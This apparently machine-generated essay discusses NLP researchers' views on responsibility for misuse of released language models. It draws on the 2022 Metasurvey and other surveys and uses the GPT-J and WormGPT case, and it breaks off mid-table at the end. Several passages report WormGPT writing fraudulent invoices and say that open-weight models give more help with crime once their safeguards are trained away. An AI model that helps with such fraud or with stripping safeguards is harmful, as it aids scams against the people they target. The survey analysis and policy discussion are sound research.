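# What language-technology researchers believe about responsibility for the misuse of their work

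## The question and the terms it depends on

Natural language processing (NLP) researchers build and study computer systems that handle human language, such as translation programs, search engines and chatbots. They often publish what they build so that others can examine it and build on it, but some people use it to do harm. NLP researchers disagree about whether a system's builders share responsibility for that harm. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers one version of this question in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, and 59% of respondents agreed that it is unethical to build and release an easily misused system.

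The field's main scientific society is the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka (2024), in *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics*, describe as being for people working on computational problems that involve human language. It organises the leading conferences and reviews and publishes research. Ethical argument came late to these venues. Hovy and Spruit (2016), in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, searched the society's archive for words beginning with "ethic" and found three results, including a panel discussion and a book review. They attributed this to NLP's focus on newspaper text and novels, which kept researchers at a distance from the people who wrote them until the field turned to social media.

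The question arose in practice with GPT-J, a text generator that the volunteer research group EleutherAI released in 2021 for anyone to download. On Hugging Face's *GPT-J 6B* page, the developers wrote that the model might produce harmful text and that nobody should deploy it without further training, supervision or moderation. EleutherAI also argued on its blog that safety researchers without large budgets needed big models to study, and that trying to keep the technology from bad actors was futile because any well-funded group could build its own. InfoQ (2021) reported this reasoning in its coverage of GPT-J.

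Two years later a seller on HackForums, a site with a busy market in cybercrime tools, offered a chatbot called WormGPT for 500 to 5,000 euros a licence. Its creator, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told Krebs on Security (2023) that the service ran on GPT-J and had about 200 paying customers, some of whom were trying to use it for phishing and ransomware. Analysts at SlashNext, an email security company, had WormGPT write a message pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice. Warminsky reports in *By criminals, for criminals* that they called the result "remarkably persuasive". Neither Krebs nor Warminsky describes a victim who lost money.

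Suppose, though, that one of those customers did rob a company. The customer is responsible, and few people would excuse the programmer. It is much less clear whether EleutherAI, or Hugging Face, whose website hosts the model, is responsible for anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists model developers, hosting platforms, and data and cloud providers as separate actors, each with its own opportunities to manage risk. In the usual vocabulary, EleutherAI is the builder of GPT-J, and the programmer is its deployer, the person who put it to use in a particular setting. Everything he and his customers did with it happened downstream, meaning after release and outside the builder's control.

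### Misuse, error and harmful intended use

Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to do harm, but systems can also do harm when nobody misuses them. ACL's *Ethics FAQ*, written for authors submitting to the society's 2021 conference, has separate questions about who might suffer if the technology works as intended, who might suffer if it fails, and what misuse is possible. A program that flags medical records for urgent treatment does harm through error if it overlooks a patient. A program can also do harm by working exactly as its designers planned. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) classes systems that predict whether offenders will commit further crimes as harmful in this way, though supporters of such systems would reject that judgement.

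Whether an act counts as misuse can depend on whose system is in question. A fraudulent invoice from WormGPT is a misuse of GPT-J, which EleutherAI released for research, but not of WormGPT, whose seller had advertised a tool for "all sorts of illegal stuff". Any argument that builders are not responsible for misuse might therefore protect EleutherAI, but it would not protect the seller.

### Two definitions of dual use

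NLP researchers usually discuss misuse under the name "dual use", which they define in two ways. Outside the field, the term often has a military meaning. The European Union, for example, applies it to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications.

Hovy and Spruit brought the term "dual use" into NLP and used it broadly, to mean the unintended harm that research does to people. Their examples include methods that can both detect and write fake reviews, and text classifiers that can decode slang but also help censors. Kaffee and colleagues define dual use more narrowly, as the malicious reuse of an artefact (a piece of code, a dataset or a model) whose makers meant no harm.

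A translation system may translate a gender-neutral word for "doctor" as masculine and one for "nurse" as feminine, even though its developers wanted accurate translation and no user has a malicious purpose. Hovy and Spruit's definition counts this as dual use because an unintended consequence of the research harms people. Kaffee and colleagues expressly exclude gender disparities in translation from their definition because nobody has maliciously reused anything. WormGPT's use of GPT-J falls under both definitions.

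Researchers disagree about how the two definitions relate. Kaffee and colleagues object that the 2016 definition leaves out malicious reuse altogether. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) treats the 2016 definition as the wider of the two and adopts it. That reading fits the 2016 text better. Hovy and Spruit explicitly worry about how other people appropriate NLP technology for their own purposes, and although a person who generates fake reviews does so deliberately, the consequence is still one the researcher did not intend.

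The narrow definition, from Kaffee and colleagues, limits dual use to violence, roughly harm without permission, and excludes sanction, which is harm that those in power regard as justified. Read literally, it would exclude some harms committed by governments. Hovy and Spruit mention stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, which can trace the origin of a historical text and can also unmask a political dissenter. If a government unmasks the dissenter and jails him under its own laws, a literal reader would have to call that sanction, not dual use. Kaffee and colleagues are unlikely to intend this, since they count government surveillance among dual-use harms elsewhere in the same paper.

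The definition of "dual use" affects what researchers are arguing about. The narrow definition excludes biased translations, so a researcher can deny that builders are responsible for dual use in that sense without taking a position on those translations. Researchers who accept responsibility under the broad definition may be thinking mainly of bias and hardly at all of criminals.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

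WormGPT went on sale with the notice "We are not responsible if you use this tool for doing bad stuff." The seller could have been denying any of four things:

1. that he had caused the harm, or helped to cause it;
2. that he deserved blame for it;
3. that he had a duty to prevent it;
4. that a court could hold him legally liable for it.

Whether a model helped cause a crime is partly a question of measurement. If a criminal could have written the same email just as easily without the model, the model contributed little. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested language models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, and compared their help with what a web search provides. It found that the models gave minimal practical help with complex crime, but that open-weight models gave substantially more after someone had trained away their safeguards.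 The finding does not show how much GPT-J helped anyone, because GPT-J is a much older model and its developers released it without the further training that ChatGPT received.

Blame depends on what people knew, what they intended and what else they could have done, as well as on what they caused. EleutherAI could accept that GPT-J was one of the causes of a fraud and still maintain that releasing it was the right decision. People can also be blamed when no harm follows. Someone who thinks it unethical to release an easily misused system would condemn the release even if, by luck, nobody ever misused it.

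A duty to prevent harm concerns future conduct, and researchers who reject blame often accept some version of this duty. Hovy and Spruit wrote that researchers "may not directly be held responsible" for the unintended consequences of their work, but that they can raise awareness of those consequences and lead the discussion about them. Van Miltenburg goes further, arguing that because researchers may be able to avoid or mitigate some dual-use problems, they have a responsibility to learn how. This duty is still modest, and he adds that not everyone needs to make ethics the focus of their research. Kaffee and colleagues argue for a stronger duty, taking the 59% figure as a sign that professionals are responsible for minimising misuse. That reading conflates two of the meanings of responsibility, since a respondent could call a careless release wrong and yet deny that researchers must keep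 policing a system afterwards.

Legal liability can differ from the other kinds of responsibility. In many countries, manufacturers must pay for injuries from defective products even without proof that anyone was careless, yet the law may impose no liability for a release that most people consider reckless. A seller's disclaimer does not settle who is responsible either.

WormGPT's maker held two of these positions at once. He disclaimed responsibility, but told Krebs on Security that he had blocked requests about murder, drug trafficking, ransomware and financial crime, and was working on blocking invoice fraud. This suggests that he either accepted a duty to prevent harm or feared the police. Meanwhile, posts from the seller's account continued to advertise malware that antivirus programs would miss.

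### What the professional code requires

ACL has adopted the June 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals in general. Under ACL's *Code of Conduct*, everyone who registers for the 2026 conference agrees to follow this code of ethics. Under the code of ethics, ACM members who recognise a breach should consider reporting it, and ACM may take remedial action. ACL conferences also have an ethics review, in which a committee examines papers that reviewers have flagged.

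Article 1.1 of the ACM code (2018) obliges computing professionals to use their skills for the benefit of society. One essential aim is to minimise the negative consequences of computing, including threats to safety, security and privacy. The wording on misuse is mild. Professionals "should consider whether" others will use their work in socially responsible ways. The previous code was stricter. Under ACM's *General Moral Imperatives*, people who design or implement systems "must attempt to ensure" responsible use.

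A builder who thinks seriously about misuse, concludes that the benefits are greater and releases the system has done what that sentence of Article 1.1 now requires, even if fraud follows. EleutherAI did roughly this with GPT-J, but under the older wording its critics could have asked what it had attempted. The same sentence also directs professionals to consider whether their work "will be broadly accessible", and for a text generator that anyone can download, broad access conflicts with responsible use. The code contains no rule for choosing between them, and ACM describes it as a basis for ethical decisions, not an algorithm for making them.

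Article 1.2 is firmer. When well-intended work leads to unintended harm, it requires "those responsible" to undo or mitigate the harm as far as possible. But it does not define who "those responsible" are when one person builds a system and a stranger misuses it, which is what NLP researchers disagree about.

### Forms of release

A builder's options for dealing with misuse depend heavily on how they released the system. Release means making a system available to others. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, described below in plain terms.

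| Level | What people outside the organisation get |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time, for example to selected users first |
| Hosted | Use of the system through the builder's own website or app |
| Cloud-based or API | A connection through which their own programs can send requests to the system |
| Downloadable | The model itself, to run on their own computers |
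| Fully open | The model together with the materials behind it, such as code and training data |

A model is "open-weight" when anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on. "Open-source" properly means more, since the weights alone do not reveal how the model was made. Solaiman finds a tension across the whole range from closed to open systems, because closed systems concentrate power in the organisations that own them, while open ones make risks harder to control.

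The builder of a hosted system keeps some control after release and can filter requests and answers, watch for signs of malicious use and close accounts. OpenAI took steps of this kind in 2026, after a lead from WhatsApp. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a Cambodia-based group that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police. Hosting did not stop the group from starting, but it gave OpenAI a way to intervene and evidence to pass on to the authorities.

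The builder of an open-weight model has to take most of its precautions against misuse before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse some requests, or decide not to release it, but users who have the weights can remove many safeguards. When WormGPT appeared, EleutherAI had no account to close, because copies of GPT-J were already on other people's computers, where the group could neither see the model's output nor recall the model.

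## What the 2022 survey of NLP researchers found

Michael and colleagues asked NLP researchers about misuse in the NLP Community Metasurvey, which ran from May to June 2022. GPT-J had been free to download for about a year, but nobody had yet advertised WormGPT, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November. Public attention then shifted abruptly. In a chart in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), a yearly collection of data about AI from Stanford University, ChatGPT first appears in the last quarter of 2022, when it accounted for 52% of all social media conversation about AI. Many papers cite the survey with the year 2023 because Michael and colleagues presented the results at that year's ACL conference, but the opinions date from before ChatGPT.

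### How the survey worked

Michael and colleagues modeled the Metasurvey on the PhilPapers Surveys, in which professional philosophers give their own positions on disputed questions and guess what other philosophers think. They suspected that NLP researchers might also misjudge one another's views, because researchers learn about their colleagues' opinions largely from invited talks, panels and social media, where prominent and controversial people get the most attention. They picked issues on which researchers publicly disagreed, tested the wording on about 26 people, and ended with 32 statements to agree or disagree with, eight of which concerned ethics.

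The survey targeted active researchers, defined as those who had co-authored at least two papers in ACL's main conferences and journals in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 met that condition, and every result below comes from them. They were about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who qualified. Nearly three quarters worked in academia, 41% were faculty or senior managers, and 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL's members. The sample is small, but *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), which surveyed 155 researchers, reports that recent surveys of the NLP community had between 135 and 327 respondents, the Metasurvey being the largest.

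For each statement, respondents chose between "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" and "disagree". The scale has no midpoint because Michael and colleagues wanted people to take a side. They told anyone with even a slight preference to pick one of the weak answers, so a person who thought "it depends, but mostly no" was supposed to answer "weakly disagree". Those who could not choose a side could answer that they were insufficiently informed, that the question was ill-posed, or that they preferred not to say.

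The published percentages exclude those three answers and combine weak and full agreement. The 59% on misuse is therefore a share of the people who took a side, and it includes those who only weakly agreed that the release was unethical. The three excluded answers together never exceeded 20% on any statement, so between 47% and 59% of all 327 respondents agreed about misuse.

After each group of statements, respondents answered the meta-questions, predicting what percentage of the target group would agree with each statement. They chose from five bands: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and 80–100%. To calculate an average, Michael and colleagues treated each prediction as the midpoint of its band. For example, if half the respondents chose 40–60% and the other half chose 60–80%, the average would be 60%, halfway between 50% and 70%.

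### Answers to the eight ethics statements

The table lists the statements from most to least popular. Words in quotation marks are the survey's own, and "ML" stands for machine learning, methods that let programs learn from data.

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "On net, NLP research has had a positive impact on the world." | 89% | 73% |
| NLP research "continuing into the future" will, on net, "have a positive impact on the world". | 87% | 71% |
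| In NLP, "ethical considerations can sometimes be at odds with the progress of science". | 74% | 59% |
| "The carbon footprint of training large models" should be "a major concern" for the field's researchers. | 60% | 58% |
| It is unethical to "build and publicly release a system" that "can easily be used in harmful ways". | 59% | 57% |
| It is "inherently unethical" to develop systems "for predicting people's internal psychological characteristics", such as emotions, gender identity or sexual orientation. | 48% | 55% |
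| "The development and deployment of NLP systems should be regulated by governments." | 41% | 35% |
| "The main ethical challenges posed by current ML systems" are in principle solvable "through improvements in data quality/coverage and model accuracy". | 25% | 47% |

Michael and colleagues included the statement on misuse to find out how far researchers feel ethically responsible for what happens to their systems downstream. They concede that it is vague, since a sensible answer depends on how easily people can misuse the system and on how its builders release it. Respondents saw only the full statement. The short title used in the charts, "It is unethical to build easily-misusable systems", leaves out the release. The AI Index also used the short title when it reprinted the results for a wider public. A reader of its chart could easily conclude that most NLP researchers object even to building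 such a system and keeping it in the laboratory, but Michael and colleagues did not ask about that case.

Most of the 59% who condemned the release of easily misused systems must have regarded such releases as exceptions in a field they otherwise thought well of. Only 11% of those who took a side denied that NLP research had done more good than harm.

In the survey, 36% of respondents also agreed that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Among those who expected NLP to have a good effect in future, 32% agreed, compared with 60% of those who did not. Overall, 23% of respondents both expected a good effect and thought such a catastrophe plausible. Michael and colleagues suggest that many of them did not take "plausible" to mean "likely", or thought the possible benefits large enough to outweigh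 the danger.

Some respondents objected to the catastrophe statement because it attributed decisions to machines. In their view, every "decision" by an AI system goes back to the people who chose its training data, its design, how to test it and where to deploy it. If they are right, people are behind any catastrophe caused by AI, but they could be the builders, the deployers or both, since each group makes some of those choices.

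Only a quarter agreed that better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems, the clearest rejection among the eight. This matters for misuse in particular, because better data may stop a translation program from assuming that doctors are men, but greater accuracy would make a text generator such as WormGPT more useful to a fraudster.

The statement on ethics and scientific progress is harder to interpret, because people could reject it for opposite reasons. Some might think that ethical problems are easy to solve, or that scientific progress matters more. Others might think that research which does ethical damage isn't progress. According to Michael and colleagues, several respondents gave this last reason in their comments and none gave the others. The 26% who rejected the statement may therefore include some of the respondents with the strictest views on research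 ethics.

Respondents could disagree with the statement on psychological characteristics and still object to almost every system of this kind. Agreeing meant condemning the development of these systems even if no one released them, and the word "inherently" allowed no exceptions. A few respondents commented that they would permit such systems only in a tiny number of carefully considered cases.

In the survey, 60% of respondents called the carbon footprint of training large models a major concern, almost exactly the share who called releasing misusable systems unethical. The shares are close even though training uses energy regardless of what users later do with the model, so the builder cannot pass responsibility for that harm on to them. The comparison is rough, because calling something a major concern is milder than calling it unethical.

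Michael and colleagues intended the regulation statement to be weak enough that anyone who favoured any government rules for NLP systems could agree, but only 41% did. Fewer people supported regulation than condemned the release of easily misused systems, so some respondents thought such releases wrong without endorsing government control of them. Several wanted to distinguish regulating development from regulating deployment, but the statement's wording did not allow this.

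### Opinions that went with condemning misuse

To find out which opinions went together, Michael and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which measure how far two sets of answers put people in the same order. They arranged the answers to each statement from "disagree" through "weakly disagree", the three non-committal answers and "weakly agree" up to "agree". Each respondent then has a rank on each statement, and people who gave the same answer share a rank. Spearman's coefficient, written ρ, is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks:

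ρ = cov(R, S) / (σ_R × σ_S)

Here R and S are the respondents' ranks on the two statements, cov(R, S) is the covariance, which is large when the ranks rise and fall together, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the ranks are. The coefficient is +1 if the respondents are in the same order on both statements, −1 if the orders are reversed, and around 0 if the answers are unrelated. Because the method uses only the order of the answers, it doesn't require the step from "disagree" to "weakly disagree" to be as big as the step from "weakly disagree" to "weakly agree".

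Respondents who agreed with the statement about misuse also tended to want more interdisciplinary work, with NLP researchers giving higher priority to sciences such as sociolinguistics, cognitive science and the study of how people use computers. The correlation was +0.28, which Michael and colleagues list as the twentieth strongest of the 417 correlations between statements from different parts of the survey. With 327 respondents, any correlation beyond 0.11 in either direction is statistically significant at the 5% level. About 20 of the 417 pairs would pass that test by chance even if none of the opinions were related, but 0.28 is well above the threshold.

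The link is nevertheless weak. The squared coefficient is about 0.08, so people's ranks on one statement account for about 8% of the variation in their ranks on the other. Of the 82% of respondents who wanted more interdisciplinary work, many saw nothing unethical in releasing an easily misused system. The survey does not explain the link. Researchers who read sociolinguistics may think more about the people a system might hurt, or both answers may reflect the same dissatisfaction with the field's priorities.

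A second technique, principal component analysis, finds groups of answers that vary together across the whole survey. Michael and colleagues turned the answers into numbers, from −1 for "disagree" to +1 for "agree", with 0 for non-committal answers, and added each person's demographic details. The calculation first finds the weighted combination of these variables on which respondents differ most. It then finds the combination that accounts for as much of the remaining difference as possible, and so on.

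The first combination concerns belief in large-scale modelling and accounts for 11.7% of the variation. The second, which Michael and colleagues named "Concern about Fast Progress", accounts for 5.5%, and the misuse statement is among its main ingredients:

| Statement (shortened) | Weight |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 0.48 |
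| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 0.38 |
| Building and releasing an easily misused system is unethical | 0.28 |
| The carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern | 0.26 |
| AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 0.24 |

AGI usually means a system with intellectual abilities about as broad as a human's, though respondents could use their own definition. The weights show how much each statement contributes to the combination and are not correlations. The figure 0.28 appears in both analyses by coincidence.

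People who condemned the release of misusable systems thus tended to think that AI was advancing quickly and that researchers ought to pay attention. Thinking poorly of the field belongs to a different combination of views, "Deep Learning Pessimism", which includes the opinion that most NLP research has dubious scientific value and doubts about whether NLP will do good in future.

The link with interdisciplinary work makes this harder to interpret. Researchers who wanted more of it were less likely to believe that language models can understand language (ρ = −0.30), and those who doubted that models can understand language were less likely to see recent work as progress towards AGI. Some researchers who were impressed by language models and some who were not seem to have condemned misuse. Neither pattern is strong enough to identify a camp. The first eight combinations account for only 41%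 of the variation, and Michael and colleagues conclude that dividing the field into a few opposing camps would describe it poorly.

### Differences between men and women

Seventy-four percent of women agreed that releasing an easily misused system is unethical, compared with 53% of men. Michael and colleagues discuss no other difference between groups on this statement. They tested the gap with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the actual answers to see how much the gap varies, and found it larger than chance would readily produce.

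The gap was not peculiar to misuse, or even to ethics:

| Opinion | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| The carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern | 78% | 51% |
| Releasing an easily misused system is unethical | 74% | 53% |
| Some important NLP problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 65% | 42% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 37% | 58% |

Women's greater concern about harm would not by itself explain the last two rows, which are about how language works and what machines can do with it.

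Gender is a poor guide to what any one researcher thought about misuse. If all 218 men and 81 women in the sample had taken a side, about 115 men and 60 women would have called the release unethical, so most of those who agreed would have been men. Knowing a researcher's gender also wouldn't help anyone guess their answer, because a majority of both men and women agreed, making "agree" the best guess for either.

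Throughout the survey, Michael and colleagues found more variation within demographic groups than between them. The strongest correlation between a demographic characteristic and a statement was −0.25, between working in industry and agreeing that private firms have too much influence on the field. The twenty strongest correlations between pairs of statements were all stronger than that. Knowing one of a researcher's other opinions was generally more informative than knowing their gender, employer or country.

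The misuse statement is not among the ten strongest demographic correlations, the weakest of which is 0.19, so any tendency for industry researchers to be more lenient about releases than academics was no stronger than that. This is despite companies releasing many of the systems in question, which their employees may not want to condemn. Women were more likely to agree with both the misuse statement and the statement on interdisciplinary work, but these tendencies are too weak to explain more than a small part of the 0.28 correlation between the two.

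### What researchers expected of one another

On misuse, the average prediction was 57%, two points below the actual figure. Collectively, NLP researchers knew that they were divided. Michael and colleagues conclude from the equally accurate predictions about AGI that a researcher who takes either side for granted when addressing the whole field will communicate badly. The same seems to apply to misuse, since about four in ten readers may reject a paper's assumption that builders must not release easily misused systems.

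The accuracy of that 57% may mean that respondents had a good sense of the disagreement about misuse, or they may have had very little idea and guessed well by luck. Michael and colleagues point out that people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle, and such a guess will be about right whenever opinion is evenly divided. Average predictions for the eight ethics statements ranged only from 35% to 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 25% to 89%.

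Individual respondents were poor at predicting their colleagues' answers. Over the whole survey, the 5% who called themselves completely confident in their predictions were wrong by an average of 20.9 percentage points. The "slightly confident" were the most accurate group, with an average error of 18.5 points. Average predictions were much closer because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. The claim that the field knew it was divided therefore applies to the average prediction, and many individual researchers probably misjudged where their colleagues stood.

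Caution alone seems unlikely to explain all the errors respondents made in predicting their colleagues' views on the neighbouring statements. In the largest error, respondents expected on average that 47% of their colleagues would think better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems, nearly twice the share who did. A researcher who wanted to argue that ethics involves more than accuracy would have expected about half the field to disagree, when three quarters of those with an opinion already agreed.

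Respondents also underestimated, by 15 points, how many colleagues saw a possible conflict between ethics and scientific progress. They underestimated how many thought NLP had done good, and how many thought it would do good in the future, by 16 points each. Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists are overrepresented in public debate. This fits the figures for NLP's impact, but does not explain why respondents expected so many colleagues to see ethics as a technical problem, which is hardly a pessimistic view.

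Many researchers greatly underestimated their colleagues' support for government regulation. Of those who took a side, 41% were in favour. The mean prediction of 35% was reasonably close, but 31% of those who made a prediction expected support to fall between 0 and 20%.

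## What other surveys of language and AI researchers found

Michael and colleagues asked whether it is unethical to release an easily misused system, but left open who is responsible for the harm. Two surveys from 2015, seven years earlier, had asked about responsibility more directly. *Yes, We Care! Results of the Ethics and Natural Language Processing Surveys* (Fort and Couillault, 2016) describes both, one of French-speaking NLP researchers and one international. Fort and Couillault wanted to measure the "moral buffer", their term for researchers' attitude to the possible uses of their results.

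### The two surveys of 2015

The French survey ran from 23 June to 30 July. Fort and Couillault advertised it at a French-language conference, on mailing lists and by personal email, and 102 people finished it. They opened the international survey, in English, on 8 September, and 200 people finished it. In *Ethics and NLP survey*, Fort (2015) encouraged people who had answered in French to take part again, so the two groups overlap to an unknown extent.

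International respondents had to say whether they considered themselves "responsible for the usages imagined from the applications/algorithms" they create. Of the 200, 52.5% answered yes, 44.5% answered no and 3% preferred not to answer. French respondents had more answers to choose from:

| Answer in the French survey | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, it is definitely my role | 40.2% |
| The whole team shares this role | 34.3% |
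| It is the role of one member of the team | 1.0% |
| My research subject is not relevant to this question | 10.8% |
| No, it is not the researcher's responsibility | 23.5% |

These shares add up to about 110%, presumably because some people chose more than one answer. The 102 respondents gave 112 answers, 77 of them for one of the first three options. If everyone answered the question, between 67 and 77 people gave the responsibility to themselves, their team or a colleague, or roughly two thirds to three quarters of the sample. Fort and Couillault describe both surveys as showing a small majority for responsibility. That fits the international figures, but the French majority was larger if shared responsibility is included.

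Only 23.5% of the French respondents denied that researchers were responsible, about half the share in the international survey. The answer options probably explain some of the difference. French respondents could answer that the whole team was responsible, while international respondents had to choose between yes and no, which some complained in their comments was too black-and-white.

The two questions also differ in meaning. The French one was about "utilisations faites", the uses people actually make of a tool. The English question's phrase, "usages imagined", is unclear and could mean either uses the researcher has thought of or uses other people think up later. Someone who accepted responsibility for the first kind but not the second could reasonably have answered yes or no. The French answers also describe responsibility as a role, which sounds more like a duty to look after a tool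 than blame for what others do with it. Both questions were about uses in general, not misuse in particular.

According to Fort and Couillault, a minority of respondents doubted that researchers had any role here, and one French comment proposed to leave ethics "in the hands of the users". Yet in the international survey, 91% thought the public was unaware of the limits and possibilities of NLP tools, and 78.5% thought the same of the authorities. At least 71 of the 200 respondents must therefore have denied responsibility for the uses of their tools while believing that the public did not understand them. These views are consistent if the respondents expected the companies that deployed the tools to take responsibility, but it would be strange to expect this of ordinary users who they believed did not understand the tools.

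In Fort and Couillault's French survey, 40.2% of respondents reported having turned down a project for ethical reasons, compared with 23.5% in their international survey. Some French respondents pointed to European funding rules, which require applicants to assess the ethics of their own projects, and Fort and Couillault suggest that these rules may explain the gap. A simpler possible explanation is that the French question asked whether people had ever "refusé ou limité" (refused or restricted) a project, while the English question asked only about refusing. Neither question asked what the objection was, so a researcher who objected to poor pay for the people labelling the data would be counted alongside one who feared misuse.

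Fort and Couillault considered their samples reasonable because the French conference usually drew 180 to 200 people and ACL's conference about 1,000. But even when a sample is large relative to a conference, the respondents can be mainly people who care about the subject. In the international survey, 73 of the 200 respondents said they were interested in joining a working group on ethics in NLP, which seems high for the field as a whole. Fort and Couillault admit that their questions leaned towards concern for ethics and that they prepared both surveys in a hurry.

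### The ACL Ethics Committee's survey of 2022

ACL created an ethics committee in October 2021. Fort was one of its three co-chairs, and Dirk Hovy, of Hovy and Spruit, was among its nine members. One of its first projects was a survey of ACL's membership, which the committee described in ACL's *2022Q1 Reports* (2022). The survey ran for about five weeks from mid-January 2022, although Fort had announced 2 February as the last day in *Call for Participation in the 2022 ACL Ethics Survey* (2022). She invited members and "other interested parties" to answer anonymously, so the respondents again selected themselves.

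Each question had a multiple-choice part and a space for explanation, and the committee tried to avoid leading people towards an answer. Three of the questions, which the committee published in its *2022Q1 Reports*, bear on responsibility for misuse:

- whom respondents would hold accountable if a language technology "is mis-used and/or causes harm";
- whether it should be possible to reject a paper "solely on ethical grounds", through ethics review;
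- whether there are "applications of NLP that should not be the topic of research".

The accountability question improved on those of 2015 by asking who was accountable instead of asking researchers only about themselves. However, the published list does not include the multiple-choice answers, so it is unclear whether respondents could name several parties. The phrase "and/or causes harm" is also a problem because it combines misuse with error, and a respondent might hold different people accountable for each. The committee introduced the question by saying that many NLP systems have dual use, but did not define the term.

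The question about rejecting papers concerned a power that ACL already had. In 2021, ACL told authors that it might reject papers over ethical or legal concerns if its conference ethics committee recommended it. People could support this power for reasons unrelated to misuse. For example, a paper based on private messages collected without consent would raise ethical concerns even if nobody could misuse the results.

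Anyone who wanted even one application forbidden had to answer yes to the question about forbidden applications, whether they would rule out only software for choosing military targets or half of current research. The Metasurvey's statement on predicting psychological characteristics, which 48% accepted, was narrower and therefore easier to interpret.

The committee had hoped to publish an analysis by the end of February 2022, but the work took until the summer of 2023. It first divided the questions among its regional subcommittees. In ACL's *2023Q1 Reports* (2023), the members said they had annotated the answers to all nine questions, one more than they had counted at the start, and were resolving differences in their annotations. They presented the results at ACL's conference in Toronto on 11 July. ACL's *Plenary* (2023) summarizes the results in general terms, reporting that ethics was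 of primary interest to the community and that respondents had given the committee a mandate to provide more training.

Only one question has detailed figures in the conference proceedings. Benotti, Fort and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Ethics in NLP Authoring and Reviewing*, describe what respondents considered the committee's most urgent tasks:

| Task | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
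| More resources and discussion forums, to raise awareness of ethical issues and clarify the policies on ethics review | 50% |
| Dedicated training materials for authors and reviewers | 36% |
| More outreach to encourage discussion of ethical research | 26% |

The three shares add up to more than 100%, so some people must have asked for more than one thing. Benotti and colleagues do not give the number of respondents. They write that a majority wanted clear guidelines on acceptable practice, but their largest figure is exactly half, and it covers forums and awareness as well as review policies.

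The committee's conference abstracts and its reports to ACL's board contain no figures on accountability, rejecting papers or forbidden applications. The full report, *Yes, We Care (more)!*, may contain them. The committee deposited it with the materials for its ethics tutorials. ACL's *2023Q3 Reports* (2023) lists it under a title that dates the survey to 2021, when the committee wrote the questions. Without those figures, we cannot compare the answers to the best-targeted question anyone has asked ACL's members about misuse with the results of other surveys.

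The published figures are weak evidence of what researchers believe about responsibility, because the question was about what a committee should do. Researchers may want training because they feel responsible for misuse and do not know how to prevent it, or because they want their papers to pass ethics review. The request for clearer review policies suggests the second motive was common.

Despite the interest in training, only about 20 people came to the committee's first tutorial, in Dubrovnik in May 2023. The committee had planned for about 100. Travel costs and competing sessions may explain some of the shortfall, and a single tutorial is weak evidence, but answering a survey takes much less effort than attending a class. The committee still cited the 2022 survey in ACL's *2025Q1 Reports* (2025) as evidence that members wanted the tutorial it was preparing for that summer.

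### Data scientists and machine-learning authors before ChatGPT

An older survey outside NLP suggests that people who work with data were less inclined to see themselves as responsible. DataKind UK (2019), a charity whose volunteers do data science for other charities, surveyed its own community and concluded that the vast majority thought others were "ultimately responsible for the effects of their work". Respondents also did not generally feel they should refuse a project because of how people might use it in future. DataKind UK linked the two findings, since someone who holds another person responsible has less reason to refuse.

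This seems to contradict the international survey of 2015, in which a small majority accepted responsibility. The word "ultimately" may account for much of the difference. A programmer can feel responsible for a tool and still think that the manager who ordered it, or the client who uses it, is ultimately responsible. Data scientists are also more likely than academics to work on projects someone else chose. In the same survey, 84% had not signed up to any code of ethics, and 38% said this was because they hadn't known such codes existed. NLP researchers now agree to one automatically when they register for ACL's conference.

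*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a larger survey published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports the views of 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. A strong majority thought that machine-learning institutions should review work for potential harms before publication. Their answers do not show whom they would blame if a review missed a possible misuse, or if a laboratory ignored the review's findings.

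The respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Such weapons are meant to kill, so this opposition is not a view on misuse. Respondents objected less to other military work, especially on logistics algorithms. An army needs logistics to fight, so perhaps they cared about how directly the research contributes to killing. If so, they might judge the builder of a general text generator less harshly than the builder of a program made for fraud, but nobody asked them to compare the two.

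*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also reports how much researchers trusted different organisations to shape AI in the public interest. Trust was high in international and scientific organisations, moderate in most Western technology companies, and low in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries. A researcher could want to hold a company responsible because they distrust it, so low trust in an organisation does not show that researchers think it has no duties.

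### AI researchers and experts since 2024

The newer surveys cover wider groups than NLP researchers, and their topics are further from the misuse of language systems. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed two groups in May 2024: 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences, and 825 American adults. They asked about AI that can feel or perceive from its own point of view. Each respondent saw seven of fourteen statements, chosen at random, about what developers and governments should do and about the risks and benefits of such systems, so only about half of each group answered any one statement.

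| Statement | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should begin implementing safeguards now against potential risks and harms | 68% agreed | 85% agreed |
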